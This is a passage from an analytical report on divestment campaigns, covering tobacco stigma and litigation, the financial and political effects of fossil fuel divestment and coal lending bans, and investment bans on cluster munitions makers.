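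The answer depends on which companies and influences are included, so the dispute remains open. The result matters less for tobacco companies than for investors, because even if the boycott did raise the cost of capital, this would have little effect on a cigarette maker that sells no new shares. Blitz and Swinkels (2021), whose study The Evidence-Based Investor summarises, found that shareholders had not financed the industry's expansion for two decades. They also found that American and British asset managers held more tobacco shares than expected, which offset the smaller holdings of pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (government-owned investment funds). This large-scale substitution left the industry's finances intact.

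### How an industry becomes stigmatised

If divestment did not hurt tobacco companies financially, it may still have worked by making them disreputable. The stages of stigma that Ansar and colleagues describe come from a model by the management researchers Devers, Dewett and Belsito, which has six. Tobacco fits the model well:

1. **A threatening issue.** In 1952 *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton", which told a mass audience about research linking smoking to cancer.
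2. **A rejected defence.** Cigarette makers published their own studies and said that filters prevented lung cancer, but scientists had rejected this claim by the early 1960s.
3. **Competing interpretations.** Supporters, opponents and neutral observers argue about what happened.
4. **Social control.** Outsiders penalise the organisation. Congress required health warnings on cigarette packs in 1965 and banned broadcast advertising from 1971.
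5. **Stigma.** A single bad image outweighs everything else people know about the organisation, and even its former defenders come to share it.
6. **Changed dealings.** Harvard's sale in 1990 is an example.

The process stops early if outsiders do not hold the organisation responsible, accept its defence or decide against a penalty.

Ansar and colleagues use this model to show how a divestment campaign could trigger an industry's loss of standing. But tobacco share sales came in the sixth stage, after doctors and regulators had done most of the damage to the industry's reputation, and universities were reacting to that damage. The sales could still have reinforced the stigma, since each announcement reminded the public of the reasons for it.

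Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, shows how stigma can wear off. It once attracted most of the disapproval aimed at the industry, but it bought large food companies and later renamed itself Altria. Disapproval fell, even though the company strengthened its lead in cigarettes over the same period.

### Whether divestment campaigns lead to restrictive laws

Ansar and colleagues' claim that past campaigns almost always won restrictive laws, "from adult services to Darfur", needs checking. They included every earlier campaign they could find, which is better than choosing only the famous successes. But campaigns that achieved nothing are less likely to leave a record, so successes are probably overrepresented among the nine they found.

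Their own table of outcomes does not support the claim either. For four of the nine campaigns, they enter "NA" in the column for effects such as new laws. These are the campaigns against gambling, nuclear power, biotechnology and pornography, which they name as a success under the label "adult services". For weapons makers, they record only that most firms escaped disapproval. Of the remaining four campaigns, those on South Africa and Sudan (over Darfur) did see Congress pass laws. For alcohol and tobacco, the table lists high taxes, but governments taxed alcohol for centuries before anyone divested from it.

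Investors' disapproval does not reliably produce restrictive laws. Ansar and colleagues date the campaign against gambling from the 1970s, yet American states then made gambling easier. Hong and Kacperczyk report that by 1999, 26 states had joined Nevada and Atlantic City in legalising casinos.

Ansar and colleagues' first example of a restrictive tobacco law is the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969. But they date the start of the tobacco campaign to the 1980s, so it cannot have caused that Act. Some pension funds also sold their tobacco holdings only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had moved towards regulation.

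The environmental charity WWF-UK paid for the study, and its chief executive sat on the panel that guided the research programme. WWF-UK had reason to welcome evidence that divestment changes laws. But much of the study would have disappointed campaigners, including its findings that share sales do little direct harm and that a campaign to ban drilling would probably fail. The funding is a reason to check the claim about laws, which is weak for reasons unrelated to WWF-UK.

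### Doctors, documents and lawsuits

The table sets the share sales beside the other events that shaped tobacco policy.

| Period | Evidence, laws and lawsuits | Share sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1964 | American Cancer Society warns about smoking; the Surgeon General, the US government's chief doctor, concludes that it causes lung cancer | No organised campaign |
| 1965–1971 | Warnings on packs; ban on broadcast advertising | No organised campaign |
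| 1980s | Surgeon General reports that smoke also harms non-smokers | Health organisations |
| 1990–1998 | FDA seeks to regulate; states sue; national settlement | Harvard, then state pension funds |
| 2003–2017 | WHO tobacco treaty | Axa, Aviva and others |

The share sales came too late to explain the first laws, but they could have contributed to the lawsuits and the settlement of the 1990s. Smokers had sued cigarette makers since the 1950s and almost always lost, partly because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, was less useful against a state. About 40 other states eventually sued as well.

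The companies' own documents further damaged their reputation. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Weeks later an anonymous sender gave a professor in San Francisco thousands of pages from inside Brown & Williamson, a large cigarette maker. In one document, from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote that nicotine is addictive. Minnesota's lawsuit forced the companies to release more than 30 million further pages. Before this, the companies could say they had been honestly mistaken about the science, but the documents persuaded many people that they had lied.

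In November 1998, the four largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four states had already settled for about $40 billion. The companies also gave up billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, closed their main lobbying and research organisations and put their internal documents online. In return, the states dropped their lawsuits. Ansar and colleagues write that the companies agreed to pay $365 billion in damages, but that is roughly the sum in a 1997 proposal, which never took effect because the Senate rejected the bill it required.

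The settlement cost the industry far more than divestment did, but smokers paid most of that cost. The largest companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack. The annual payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so the settlement gave the states a financial interest in the industry's survival. Many states later limited the bond a tobacco company must post when it appeals a verdict, so that one large defeat in court would not bankrupt it and end the payments.

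Supporters of divestment argue that it helped to build the political pressure behind all this. Meir Statman, a finance professor quoted by Ansar and colleagues, called the demands for share sales "prominent banners" that rallied people to political action, which he credits with the taxes and settlements. He gives no way to separate the effect of these demands from that of the lawsuits. The companies' released documents provide better evidence. Wander and Malone, two researchers who studied them, found that Philip Morris worked to influence the debate about divestment and the legal arguments in it. The company would have had little reason to do this if it had cared only about the money, since other investors were ready to buy the shares. Divestment probably added to the industry's disgrace in the 1990s, but much less than the medical evidence, the documents and the lawsuits did.

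### Stigma written into a treaty

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, wrote distrust of the tobacco industry into international law. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Governments normally consult the businesses they regulate, but under this rule they must treat cigarette makers as opponents of health policy, however well a particular company behaves, which stigmatises the whole industry.

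The released documents helped produce the rule. In 2000 a WHO committee used them to show that tobacco companies had tried for years to undermine the organisation's work, for example by paying apparently independent experts. The treaty negotiations began the same year. Divestment had no obvious part in this, though the rule later gave campaigners an argument for more divestment.

In 2008 the treaty's members agreed on guidelines for applying Article 5.3. The guidelines recommend that officials meet the industry only when strictly necessary, make those meetings public, and refuse its donations and partnerships. They also recommend that public bodies hold no financial interest in tobacco. The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds tells its members in *Divestment: a spotlight on tobacco* that the convention prohibits such investments. That overstates the rule, because the article does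 not mention investments and the guidelines are only recommendations. Still, a public fund that owns tobacco shares now has to explain why it is ignoring the guidelines.

The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so Article 5.3 does not bind the country where the divestment campaign began. The guidelines also make an exception for governments that own tobacco companies, although they ask those governments to keep the business separate from health policy. China's state monopoly is the largest cigarette maker in the world, and Japanese law requires the government to own at least a third of Japan Tobacco.

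## Fossil fuels: share sales, bank lending and political backlash

The fossil fuel campaign is the largest divestment campaign so far, and economists have studied its financial effects closely. The share sales did almost no damage, but coal companies suffered when banks stopped lending to them and insurers stopped covering them, and some mines and power plants closed. Oil and gas companies kept their financing, and several American states passed laws to punish financial firms that joined the campaign.

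### What the campaign asked for and what investors sold

In 2012 the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who co-founded 350.org, called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in *Rolling Stone*. 350.org then began helping students press their universities to sell their fossil fuel shares. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who study organisations, write in The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment* that 350.org wanted to "revoke the social license" of the industry, meaning the public's willingness to let it operate. It also wanted to restrict the companies' cash flows and depress their share prices, so it sought both stigma and economic damage from the start.

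By the early 2020s more than 1,500 institutions had joined, including Harvard, New York City, the Irish government and the World Council of Churches. Together they controlled almost $40 trillion. That figure, like the $14 trillion counted in 2020, is the institutions' total assets, not the value of what they sold.

Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion in assets, including $4 billion in fossil fuel companies, of which $200 million is in coal. If the fund promises to sell only its coal shares, it adds $100 billion to the campaign's total, 500 times the value of the shares it promises to sell. A fund that never owned any oil shares would also add all its assets to the total.

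### The effect of share sales on the cost of capital

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate that socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth. They also derived a formula for what happens to a company's cost of capital when such investors refuse to own its shares. They call the targeted companies "dirty" and the rest "clean". The extra return that dirty companies must offer, compared with clean ones, is approximately

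MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²).

- **MRP** is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return investors expect for holding shares instead of safe government debt. Historically it has been about 6%.
- **V** is the fraction of the stock market's value that the dirty companies make up.
- **γ** (gamma) is the fraction of investors' wealth that refuses to hold dirty shares.
- **ρ** (rho) is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. It is 1 if they always move together and 0 if their movements are unrelated.

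The third part of the formula measures how many more dirty shares neutral investors have to hold. If investors with 2% of all wealth refuse to own them, the investors with the other 98% each have to hold about 2% more (0.02/0.98). If investors with half of all wealth refuse, the rest each have to hold twice as many.

As with tobacco shares, neutral investors want to be paid for the risk of holding more dirty shares, but only for the part clean shares don't also carry. The last part of the formula, 1 − ρ², measures that part. Boycotters sell dirty shares and buy clean ones, so neutral investors do the reverse. If the two kinds of share nearly always rise and fall together, the swap hardly changes a neutral investor's risk, and a tiny discount is enough to make it worthwhile.

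To put numbers in, Berk and van Binsbergen used an index of American shares. They counted as clean the companies that also belong to FTSE4Good, a version of the index for socially conscious investors, and counted the others as dirty. Dirty companies made up 27% of the market's value, and the correlation was 0.93. With 2% of wealth refusing to hold them, the formula gives

6% × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%.

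This is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company whose investors want 8% a year would have to offer them 8.0044% instead. A project that earns $8 million a year forever is worth $100 million at 8% and about $55,000 less at the higher rate, which is too small a difference for any company to cancel it.

Trade groups for socially responsible investing give much higher figures for γ, up to about a third. Berk says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* that the best-known estimate is almost certainly too high. Even a third would raise the cost of capital by only 0.106 percentage points. Berk and van Binsbergen find that investors holding more than 80% of wealth would have to join the boycott for it to have a material effect. At 80%, the formula gives an increase of about 0.9 percentage points, which would cut the value of the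 $100 million project by roughly $10 million.

The dirty group in this calculation is much broader than the fossil fuel industry. Fossil fuel companies alone make up less of the market, which lowers V, but their shares follow the oil price, so they move more independently of other shares, which raises 1 − ρ². The two changes roughly cancel. If V were 5% and the correlation 0.6, the result would be about 0.4 basis points. Oil shares also fluctuate more than the market, which the simplified formula leaves out, but even doubling the result to allow for this would leave it below one basis point.

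Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in real prices, using American companies that joined or left FTSE4Good between 2002 and 2021. The largest social index fund follows this list, so a company that joins gains a buyer. Share prices rose by 0.24% when companies joined, too little to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence about the effect of a mass boycott, though, because the fund held only about $12 billion in a market worth $50 trillion.

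The formula has limits too. The 2% comes from mutual funds, so it leaves out universities and pension funds that exclude oil shares from portfolios they run themselves. The formula also assumes that neutral investors trade freely and spread their money across the whole market. Hong and Kacperczyk estimated that shunned tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares earned about 3 extra percentage points a year, hundreds of times more than the formula gives at 2%. Either those returns had another cause, as Blitz and Fabozzi argue, or real investors are much slower than the formula assumes to buy the shares that others sell. Even if the formula is wrong, serious financial damage would be hard to find in the oil companies' accounts, since the largest of them pay for most of their investment out of profits.

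### Whether dearer capital reduces pollution

A campaign that did raise polluters' cost of capital could still make pollution worse. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, measured how a company's environmental impact changes when its cost of capital changes. Cheaper finance for companies that were already clean made almost no difference to their impact, while more expensive finance for heavily polluting companies made them pollute significantly more.

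One likely reason is that clean equipment costs money now and pays off later. Suppose a steelmaker can spend $100 million on a cleaner furnace that saves $14 million a year for 12 years. If its investors want an 8% annual return, those savings are worth about $106 million today, so the furnace is worth buying. If they want 12%, the savings are worth about $87 million, and the company keeps its old furnace.

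Hartzmark and Shue also criticise investors who judge companies by percentage cuts in emissions. If an insurer that emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide cuts its emissions by 10%, it saves 100 tonnes. A power company that emits 10 million tonnes saves 100,000 tonnes with a 1% cut, but looks worse by this measure. If investors reward the insurer and shun the power company, the power company has little reason to improve.

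This objection matters little for share sales, because a change of 0.44 basis points in the cost of capital is too small to deter anyone from buying a furnace. It is more serious for campaigns aimed at lenders, which can raise that cost by much more.

### Banks that stopped lending to coal

Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, identified 82 banks that had promised to restrict their lending to coal. These banks published 126 policy statements between 2014 and 2021. Before adopting the policies, they had provided about 60% of the coal industry's debt finance.

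The banks' promises varied widely. MUFG, a large Japanese bank, only ruled out financing for new coal power plants and for mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays, a British bank, stopped financing new coal mines and plants and began phasing out loans to companies that earn much of their revenue from coal. Green and Vallee listed possible coal deals and scored each policy by the fraction it would prohibit, using the strictest version due to take effect by 2030. MUFG scored 0.14 and Barclays 0.93.

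They first checked whether the banks kept their promises by comparing banks that lent to the same coal company in the same year. If the company simply wanted less money, all its banks should have lent less. The banks with strict policies lent significantly less than the others, so the policies must have made a difference.

They then measured how badly each coal company was affected:

exposure = sum over its banks of (share of the company's past borrowing from that bank) × (strictness of that bank's policy).

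For example, a company that had borrowed 60% from Barclays and 40% from MUFG would have an exposure of 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 0.61, once both policies were fully in force. The borrowing shares come from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed, so companies could not have chosen their banks with the policies in mind. The study compares companies of similar size in the same country, which removes the effect of national climate laws and local electricity prices.

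A company with one standard deviation more exposure (a typical difference between companies) borrowed about 20% less per year. The effect was greater for small companies and those most dependent on coal. Green and Vallee found no sign that companies replaced the lost loans by borrowing from other banks or issuing shares. In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian mining company, described its banking relationships as strong, but in 2023 he said it was "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to raise money.

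Coal power plants also closed sooner. After 2015, a plant whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure was 41% more likely to close in a given year. So if 2 in 100 plants would normally close in a year, almost 3 in 100 of the more exposed plants would. Exposure did not predict closures before 2015, when the policies were not yet in force. Plants that stayed open also emitted less, probably because they ran for fewer hours.

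*Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates in its published version that the policies cut greenhouse gas emissions by 0.62 gigatons (billion tonnes), roughly the lifetime emissions of 12 million petrol cars. An early version estimated a cut of one gigaton, but that was an upper limit because it left out emissions from the plants that replaced the lost electricity.

This is the opposite of what Hartzmark and Shue's result might suggest, probably because coal plants have few ways to become clean. A steelmaker without money keeps its dirty furnace, but a coal plant needs money for repairs just to stay open. When it closes, its replacement is almost certainly cleaner, since no common source of electricity emits more carbon than coal.

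Five banks account for 88% of the weight in the study's main estimate, so an unrelated change at one or two of them could distort the result. The study also can't rule out that banks dropped the companies they expected to decline anyway, although the companies' earlier borrowing showed no such pattern.

Other research on bank policies found much smaller effects. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied banks' earlier promises to stop financing mountaintop removal mining. On average, neither lending nor mining changed much, although large banks and banks under media pressure did cut their loans. They suspect that the banks made the promises to improve their image. Green and Vallee also cite a study of Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department programme that pressed banks to drop certain customers. Those customers replaced all the lost money through new lenders. Few banks took part in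 either case, so customers had many other lenders to turn to, whereas the coal policies covered most of the industry's lenders.

### Insurers and coal mines

American coal mines can't operate legally without insurance, so an insurer could in principle shut a mine by leaving. *Insurers' Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, 2025) tested this with insurance certificates, obtained through freedom of information requests, that name every insurer of each mine. It combined the certificates with ratings of insurers' coal policies by Insure Our Future, a coalition of campaign groups.

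Insurers that adopted a coal policy cut the number of mines they covered by 16% and the amount of coal by 66%, compared with other insurers. To separate the effect of the policy from the condition of the mine, Carradori and colleagues compared different insurers of the same mine at the same time. An insurer that adopted a coal policy was 12.7 percentage points less likely to keep covering the mine. Most of the drop came within a year, which fits the usual length of an insurance contract.

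Mines found no replacement for about 36% of the insurer relationships they lost. Mines that had used at least one of the departing insurers became 2.8 percentage points more likely to be abandoned, compared with a usual rate of 11%. The effect was no larger at mines with poor safety records and seemed stronger where coal prices were high, so it is unlikely that the insurers were simply leaving dangerous or unprofitable mines.

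These numbers are smaller than one might expect for legally required insurance. The typical mine had about two insurers at a time, and most mines that lost one found another or carried on without a replacement. Substitution only limited the damage here, whereas in the stock market it cancelled the damage.

### Why oil and gas were harder to hurt

Green and Vallee chose coal because they expected lenders to have more power there than almost anywhere else. Coal mines and power plants need large upfront investments that take decades to earn back. Much of that money comes from banks that already know the company or the project, and a new bank would have to spend time and money learning the same things. Many coal companies are also too small to borrow easily on the bond market.

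Large oil companies are in a much stronger position. They pay for most new wells from the profits of old ones, sell bonds to investors around the world, and can choose among many banks. Much of the world's oil also belongs to state companies such as Saudi Aramco, and their government owners will not sell in protest. Coal was also already losing customers to cheap gas and renewable energy in rich countries, so some plants were close to shutting when the banks withdrew. Oil has had no equally cheap replacement in aviation, shipping or chemicals.

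Far fewer banks and insurers restricted oil and gas, and those that did started later. Cojoianu and colleagues found in 2021 that oil and gas companies raised less new money in countries with stronger divestment movements, but that banks in those countries lent more to oil and gas companies abroad.

Total lending has continued to grow. Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), the website of a yearly report by environmental groups, counts $8.7 trillion of fossil fuel financing by the 65 biggest banks over ten years. In 2025 they provided $906 billion, 8% more than in 2024, according to Terra Daily's *Banks ramped up fossil fuel investment in 2025*. Only 26 of the 65 reduced their financing. JPMorgan Chase provided the most, at $58.2 billion. Financing for expanding fossil fuel production and infrastructure rose faster, by 27% to $508 billion, according to Niu (2026), *化石燃料融资再度攀升*, a Chinese news article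 on the report.

These totals include loans as well as bonds and shares that banks helped companies sell. JPMorgan says its own figures give a fuller picture. But banks clearly have not abandoned the industry. Sustainability Online's *Major banks financing fossil fuels more than sustainable energy* (2026) reports that their financing of sustainable energy rose slightly in 2025 but remained well below their financing of fossil fuels.

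### News coverage and public opinion

Schifeling and Hoffman studied 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015 to see whether the campaign's ideas had spread into the wider public debate. They used software to map which words and topics appeared together.

They were looking for a radical flank effect, which the sociologist Herbert Haines described in a 1984 study of the civil rights movement. Many white Americans at first saw Martin Luther King as too radical, but he seemed moderate once Malcolm X became prominent. Radicals can also damage moderates if the public comes to see the whole movement as extreme.

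Divestment quickly became a major news topic, and Schifeling and Hoffman argue that it made a carbon tax look moderate by comparison. They also found that the moral attack turned into a financial argument. Business publications such as *The Economist* began to discuss "stranded assets", meaning oil and coal reserves that would lose their value if governments limited emissions. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England then repeated the argument.

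However, the financial argument was older than the campaign. The London research group Carbon Tracker published *Unburnable Carbon* in 2011, and McKibben based his 2012 article partly on its numbers. Hoffman says in University of Michigan News' *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* that few journalists wrote about cap-and-trade, a system of tradable emission permits, before the campaign. That is hard to accept, because the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009 after a long public fight. The campaign probably gave these ideas a larger audience, but the articles can't show how much attention the ideas would have received without it in the years before the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

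News coverage also needs to change people's minds. In 2021 researchers tested whether it does with nearly 4,000 people in the United States, India and South Africa. Most read a news article about 1,000 organisations that, depending on the version, decided to sell or keep their fossil fuel holdings. A later group of Americans watched a video by 350.org. Afterwards everyone answered questions about climate policies such as taxes, regulation and government spending.

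Reading or hearing about divestment made no detectable difference to support for these policies and had no consistent effect on opinions of fossil fuel companies. People did take in the information, since those who read that the organisations had divested were more likely to think divestment was becoming common. Perhaps their views on climate policy didn't change because most people had already made up their minds.

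The experiments used a single article or video, which is a weak imitation of a ten-year campaign. They also don't measure effects on a small number of influential people, such as bank directors, regulators and students who later become activists. But they are evidence against the idea that divestment announcements win over the general public, which many campaigners regard as their main route to new laws.

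### State laws against boycotts of energy companies

In the United States, the clearest laws to result from the campaign were ones opposing it. Texas's Senate Bill 13, passed in 2021, requires state pension funds to sell their shares in financial companies that "boycott" energy companies, and bars public bodies from signing larger contracts with firms that do so. A company counts as boycotting if it refuses to deal with fossil fuel firms without an "ordinary business purpose". So a bank may refuse to lend to a coal mine because the loan is risky, but not because it objects to burning coal.

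In 2022 the Texas comptroller, who manages the state's finances, named ten companies as boycotters. They included BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and the European banks BNP Paribas and UBS. In 2024 a Texas fund that supports public schools withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock. That was less than a thousandth of the money BlackRock managed, so the withdrawal did BlackRock about as little financial harm as the campaigners' share sales did to fossil fuel companies.

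West Virginia had more success with a similar law. In 2022 it barred five financial companies, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, from state banking contracts. A sixth, U.S. Bancorp, avoided the ban after it dropped its policies against financing coal. Oklahoma and Kentucky passed their own versions the same year, though a judge blocked Oklahoma's in 2024.

When Texas enforced Senate Bill 13 and a similar law protecting gun companies, five of the largest banks that sold bonds for Texas cities and school districts left the market. The economists Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov estimated that, because the remaining banks competed less, borrowers paid an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on bonds they issued in the first eight months. City bonds, like coal loans, depend on a small number of banks, so replacing the ones that left was expensive.

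Republican officials also attacked the alliances that financial firms used to coordinate their climate promises. In 2023 state attorneys general warned members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance that they might be breaking competition law. Most of the large members left, and the alliance closed the following year.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted a little longer. Its members had promised in 2021 to bring their lending into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. Jung, Santos and Seltzer (2023) found that banks in the alliance reduced their exposure to climate policy more than other banks did, mainly by cutting loans to the riskiest industries, though banks already planning such cuts may have been more likely to join. The six largest American banks left in the weeks around the start of 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and the alliance shut down that October.

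Until 2025, federal regulators examined banks for "reputational risk", the danger that a disreputable customer would damage the bank. Campaigners could use these checks against a company by damaging its reputation. The regulators ended the checks that year, and Trump ordered them to stop banks from turning customers away because of their politics, religion or lawful business.

### Citigroup after years of protest

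Citigroup has been a target of environmental campaigners for longer than almost any other bank. Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, began a campaign against it in 2000, and the bank agreed to an environmental policy in 2004. In the summer of 2024, climate activists repeatedly blocked the entrance to its New York headquarters, and police made hundreds of arrests. By campaigners' count, Citigroup's fossil fuel financing rose by about $15 billion that year. In 2025 it was still the world's fifth-largest fossil fuel financier, according to Niu.

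Citigroup might have lent even more without the protests, and one bank is not enough to show whether protests reduce lending. BNP Paribas, UBS and the Spanish bank La Caixa made the largest cuts in 2025. All three are European, and European banks had also adopted the earliest and strictest coal policies, so a bank's home country seems to have influenced its lending at least as much as protests against it did.

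### What policy the campaign can claim

The campaign's clearest legislative successes are limits on what public funds may own. In 2015, California told its two largest public pension funds to sell their coal shares. Ireland passed a law in 2018 that requires its state investment fund to sell its fossil fuel holdings, and Maine passed a broader law than California's in 2021. These laws follow directly from the campaign's demands, but none stops anyone from drilling for or burning oil.

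The United States has no federal carbon tax. Its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, mainly subsidised clean energy, and Congress repealed many of the subsidies in 2025. The law also barred the government from approving new wind and solar projects on federal land and seabed unless it kept offering leases there to oil and gas companies. France, Denmark and Ireland have stopped issuing new licences to explore for oil, which is much closer to what the campaign wanted. But they produce very little of the world's oil, and nobody has shown that divestment influenced their decisions.

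The rules that make companies report how climate change could affect their business are a better case. The Bank of England's governor, Mark Carney, warned insurers about stranded assets in 2015, and Britain made climate reporting compulsory for its largest companies in 2022. The campaign had helped spread the argument about stranded assets, although Carbon Tracker and the financial regulators would probably have made it anyway. The United States adopted a weaker rule in 2024 and stopped defending it in court a year later.

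The coal closures are the campaign's largest measurable result, and they happened without governments changing their policies in response. If anything, existing climate policies helped campaigners win over financial firms. Carradori and colleagues found that insurers from countries with stronger climate policies were more likely to restrict coal, and their restrictions were tighter.

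## Cluster munitions: investment bans alongside a treaty

Governments have banned cluster munitions outright by treaty, while neither the tobacco nor the fossil fuel campaign achieved an outright ban. Most of the pressure on investors came after the treaty and relied on it for authority. Several companies stopped making the weapons, but the countries that use them most never joined the treaty, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has weakened support for it.

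A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode when they land and, like landmines, go on killing people for years. President Barack Obama said that the United States had dropped some 270 million submunitions on Laos during the Vietnam War (quoted in Abramson and Jensen, *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*, 2016). Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Of the victims whose status was recorded, 87% were civilians.

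### How the ban came about

Human Rights Watch and other groups founded the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003 to campaign against the weapon. Their case became much harder to ignore in 2006, when Israel fired as many as four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, mostly in the last days of a war. The United Nations estimated that up to a million did not explode, and farmers found them in their fields and orchards.

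Governments first discussed a response to cluster munitions in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. Its consensus rule blocked negotiations in November 2006. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, and in Dublin on 30 May 2008 more than 100 of them adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States, Russia, China and Israel did not join.

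The convention bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of cluster munitions, which it defines as weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, homes in on a single target and can disable itself. Because these criteria concern how a weapon is built, an expert can tell whether a shell is banned by examining it.

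By July 2026, 112 states had joined the treaty. Its *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) reports that members have destroyed all the stockpiles they reported, nearly 1.5 million weapons holding 179 million submunitions. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) found no confirmed case of a member using or producing the weapon since 2008.

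### Investment bans and blacklists

A few investors and governments acted before the treaty existed. Norway's oil fund sold its holdings in seven makers of cluster munitions in 2005. In March 2007, Belgium, which had already banned the weapons, became the first country to ban investment in companies that make them. Ireland's state pension fund withdrew €27 million from six companies in 2008, and a law passed that year barred it from reinvesting.

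Other countries followed after the treaty. Italy made financial help for producers a crime in 2011, with prison terms of three to twelve years, and Switzerland passed a ban in 2012. *Countries' best practices* (2018), by PAX, the Dutch peace group that leads the investment campaign, lists 11 countries with such laws. The secretariat of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) counted 12 in April 2026, so the spread of these laws has almost stopped.

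In *Financing Our Final Hour*, a study of investor campaigns against global risks, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) write that such campaigns were closely involved in the diplomacy behind the weapons treaties. The dates suggest they played a small part in the cluster munitions treaty. Stop Explosive Investments, the international campaign aimed at investors, started in 2009, a year after governments adopted the treaty.

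The treaty forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it bans. It does not mention investment, but PAX argues that lending to a producer is a form of assistance, and by 2018, 35 governments had said they agreed. That reading gives a fund manager a legal reason for refusing to invest, which is easier to defend to clients than a moral preference.

A fund usually builds its blacklist by hiring a research firm to identify every company that makes the weapon or parts designed for it. The fund excludes each company entirely, because a company can move money between its divisions. If a bank lends an arms maker $100 million for a new helicopter, the company can spend the $100 million it would have used for the helicopter on cluster bombs. PAX knows of no loan made specifically for cluster munitions, so a ban on such loans alone would not have stopped any loan it knows of.

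The laws are weaker than the blacklists. Belgium's law required the government to publish a list of banned companies, but the government still had not done so more than ten years later. The law also exempts funds that track a stock market index. Ireland's law covers only central government money, though the state fund applies it strictly. A minister told the Oireachtas (2024), Ireland's parliament, that the fund regularly screens its investments and publishes its exclusion list.

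### Why Textron stopped

Textron, which also makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, was the last American producer of cluster munitions. The American military had not budgeted for new ones since 2007, so Textron sold its Sensor Fuzed Weapon to foreign governments, and each sale needed approval from the president's administration and Congress.

Saudi Arabia used the weapon in Yemen in 2015. Human Rights Watch found some that had malfunctioned, although the United States allowed exports only of cluster munitions with a failure rate below 1%. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia, and in June the House of Representatives came within 12 votes of blocking them by law.

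Textron announced on 30 August that it would stop making cluster bombs. Its *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice to investors required by US law, cited reduced orders and added that the "current political environment" had made export approvals difficult to obtain. Textron still defended the weapon: its spokesman, quoted in ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production*, called it smart and reliable and mentioned only the fall in orders.

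Campaigners also credit investors for Textron's decision to stop producing cluster munitions. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* quotes a financial analyst who thought the weapon had limited the "ownability" of Textron's shares among foreign funds, and that most European funds might now buy them. This is good evidence that some funds excluded Textron, but weaker evidence that this hurt the company. PAX found 49 institutions with $12.4 billion invested in Textron that same year, so investors without such exclusions had evidently filled the gap.

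The exclusions may still have made Textron's decision easier, but the company's account fits the dates better. Pictures of dead civilians in Yemen made the weapon an embarrassment in Washington, politicians held up the exports, and without exports Textron had no customers. On this account, stigma influenced the government, and the government's decision then caused the economic damage.

Singapore Technologies Engineering is a clearer success for the investor campaign. When it gave up cluster munitions in 2015, its president wrote to PAX that it did so partly because investors often asked about its position. A third company, Orbital ATK, announced its exit in 2017, but it had made rocket motors only for Textron's weapon, so it had already lost its only buyer.

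Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* reports that the US government has taken no step to prohibit production since Textron's exit from cluster munitions. Profundo (2016), a Dutch research firm, warned within three months of the exit that Textron had not acted on principle and might reconsider under a new administration.

### What the investment totals measure

PAX regularly counts the institutions that invest in producers and adds up their loans, shares and bonds. It published its early counts under its former name, IKV Pax Christi.

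| Year of count | Institutions | Amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 137 | $43 billion |
| 2013 | 139 | $24 billion |
| 2016 | 158 | $28 billion |
| 2017 | 166 | $31 billion |
| 2018 | 88 | $8.7 billion |

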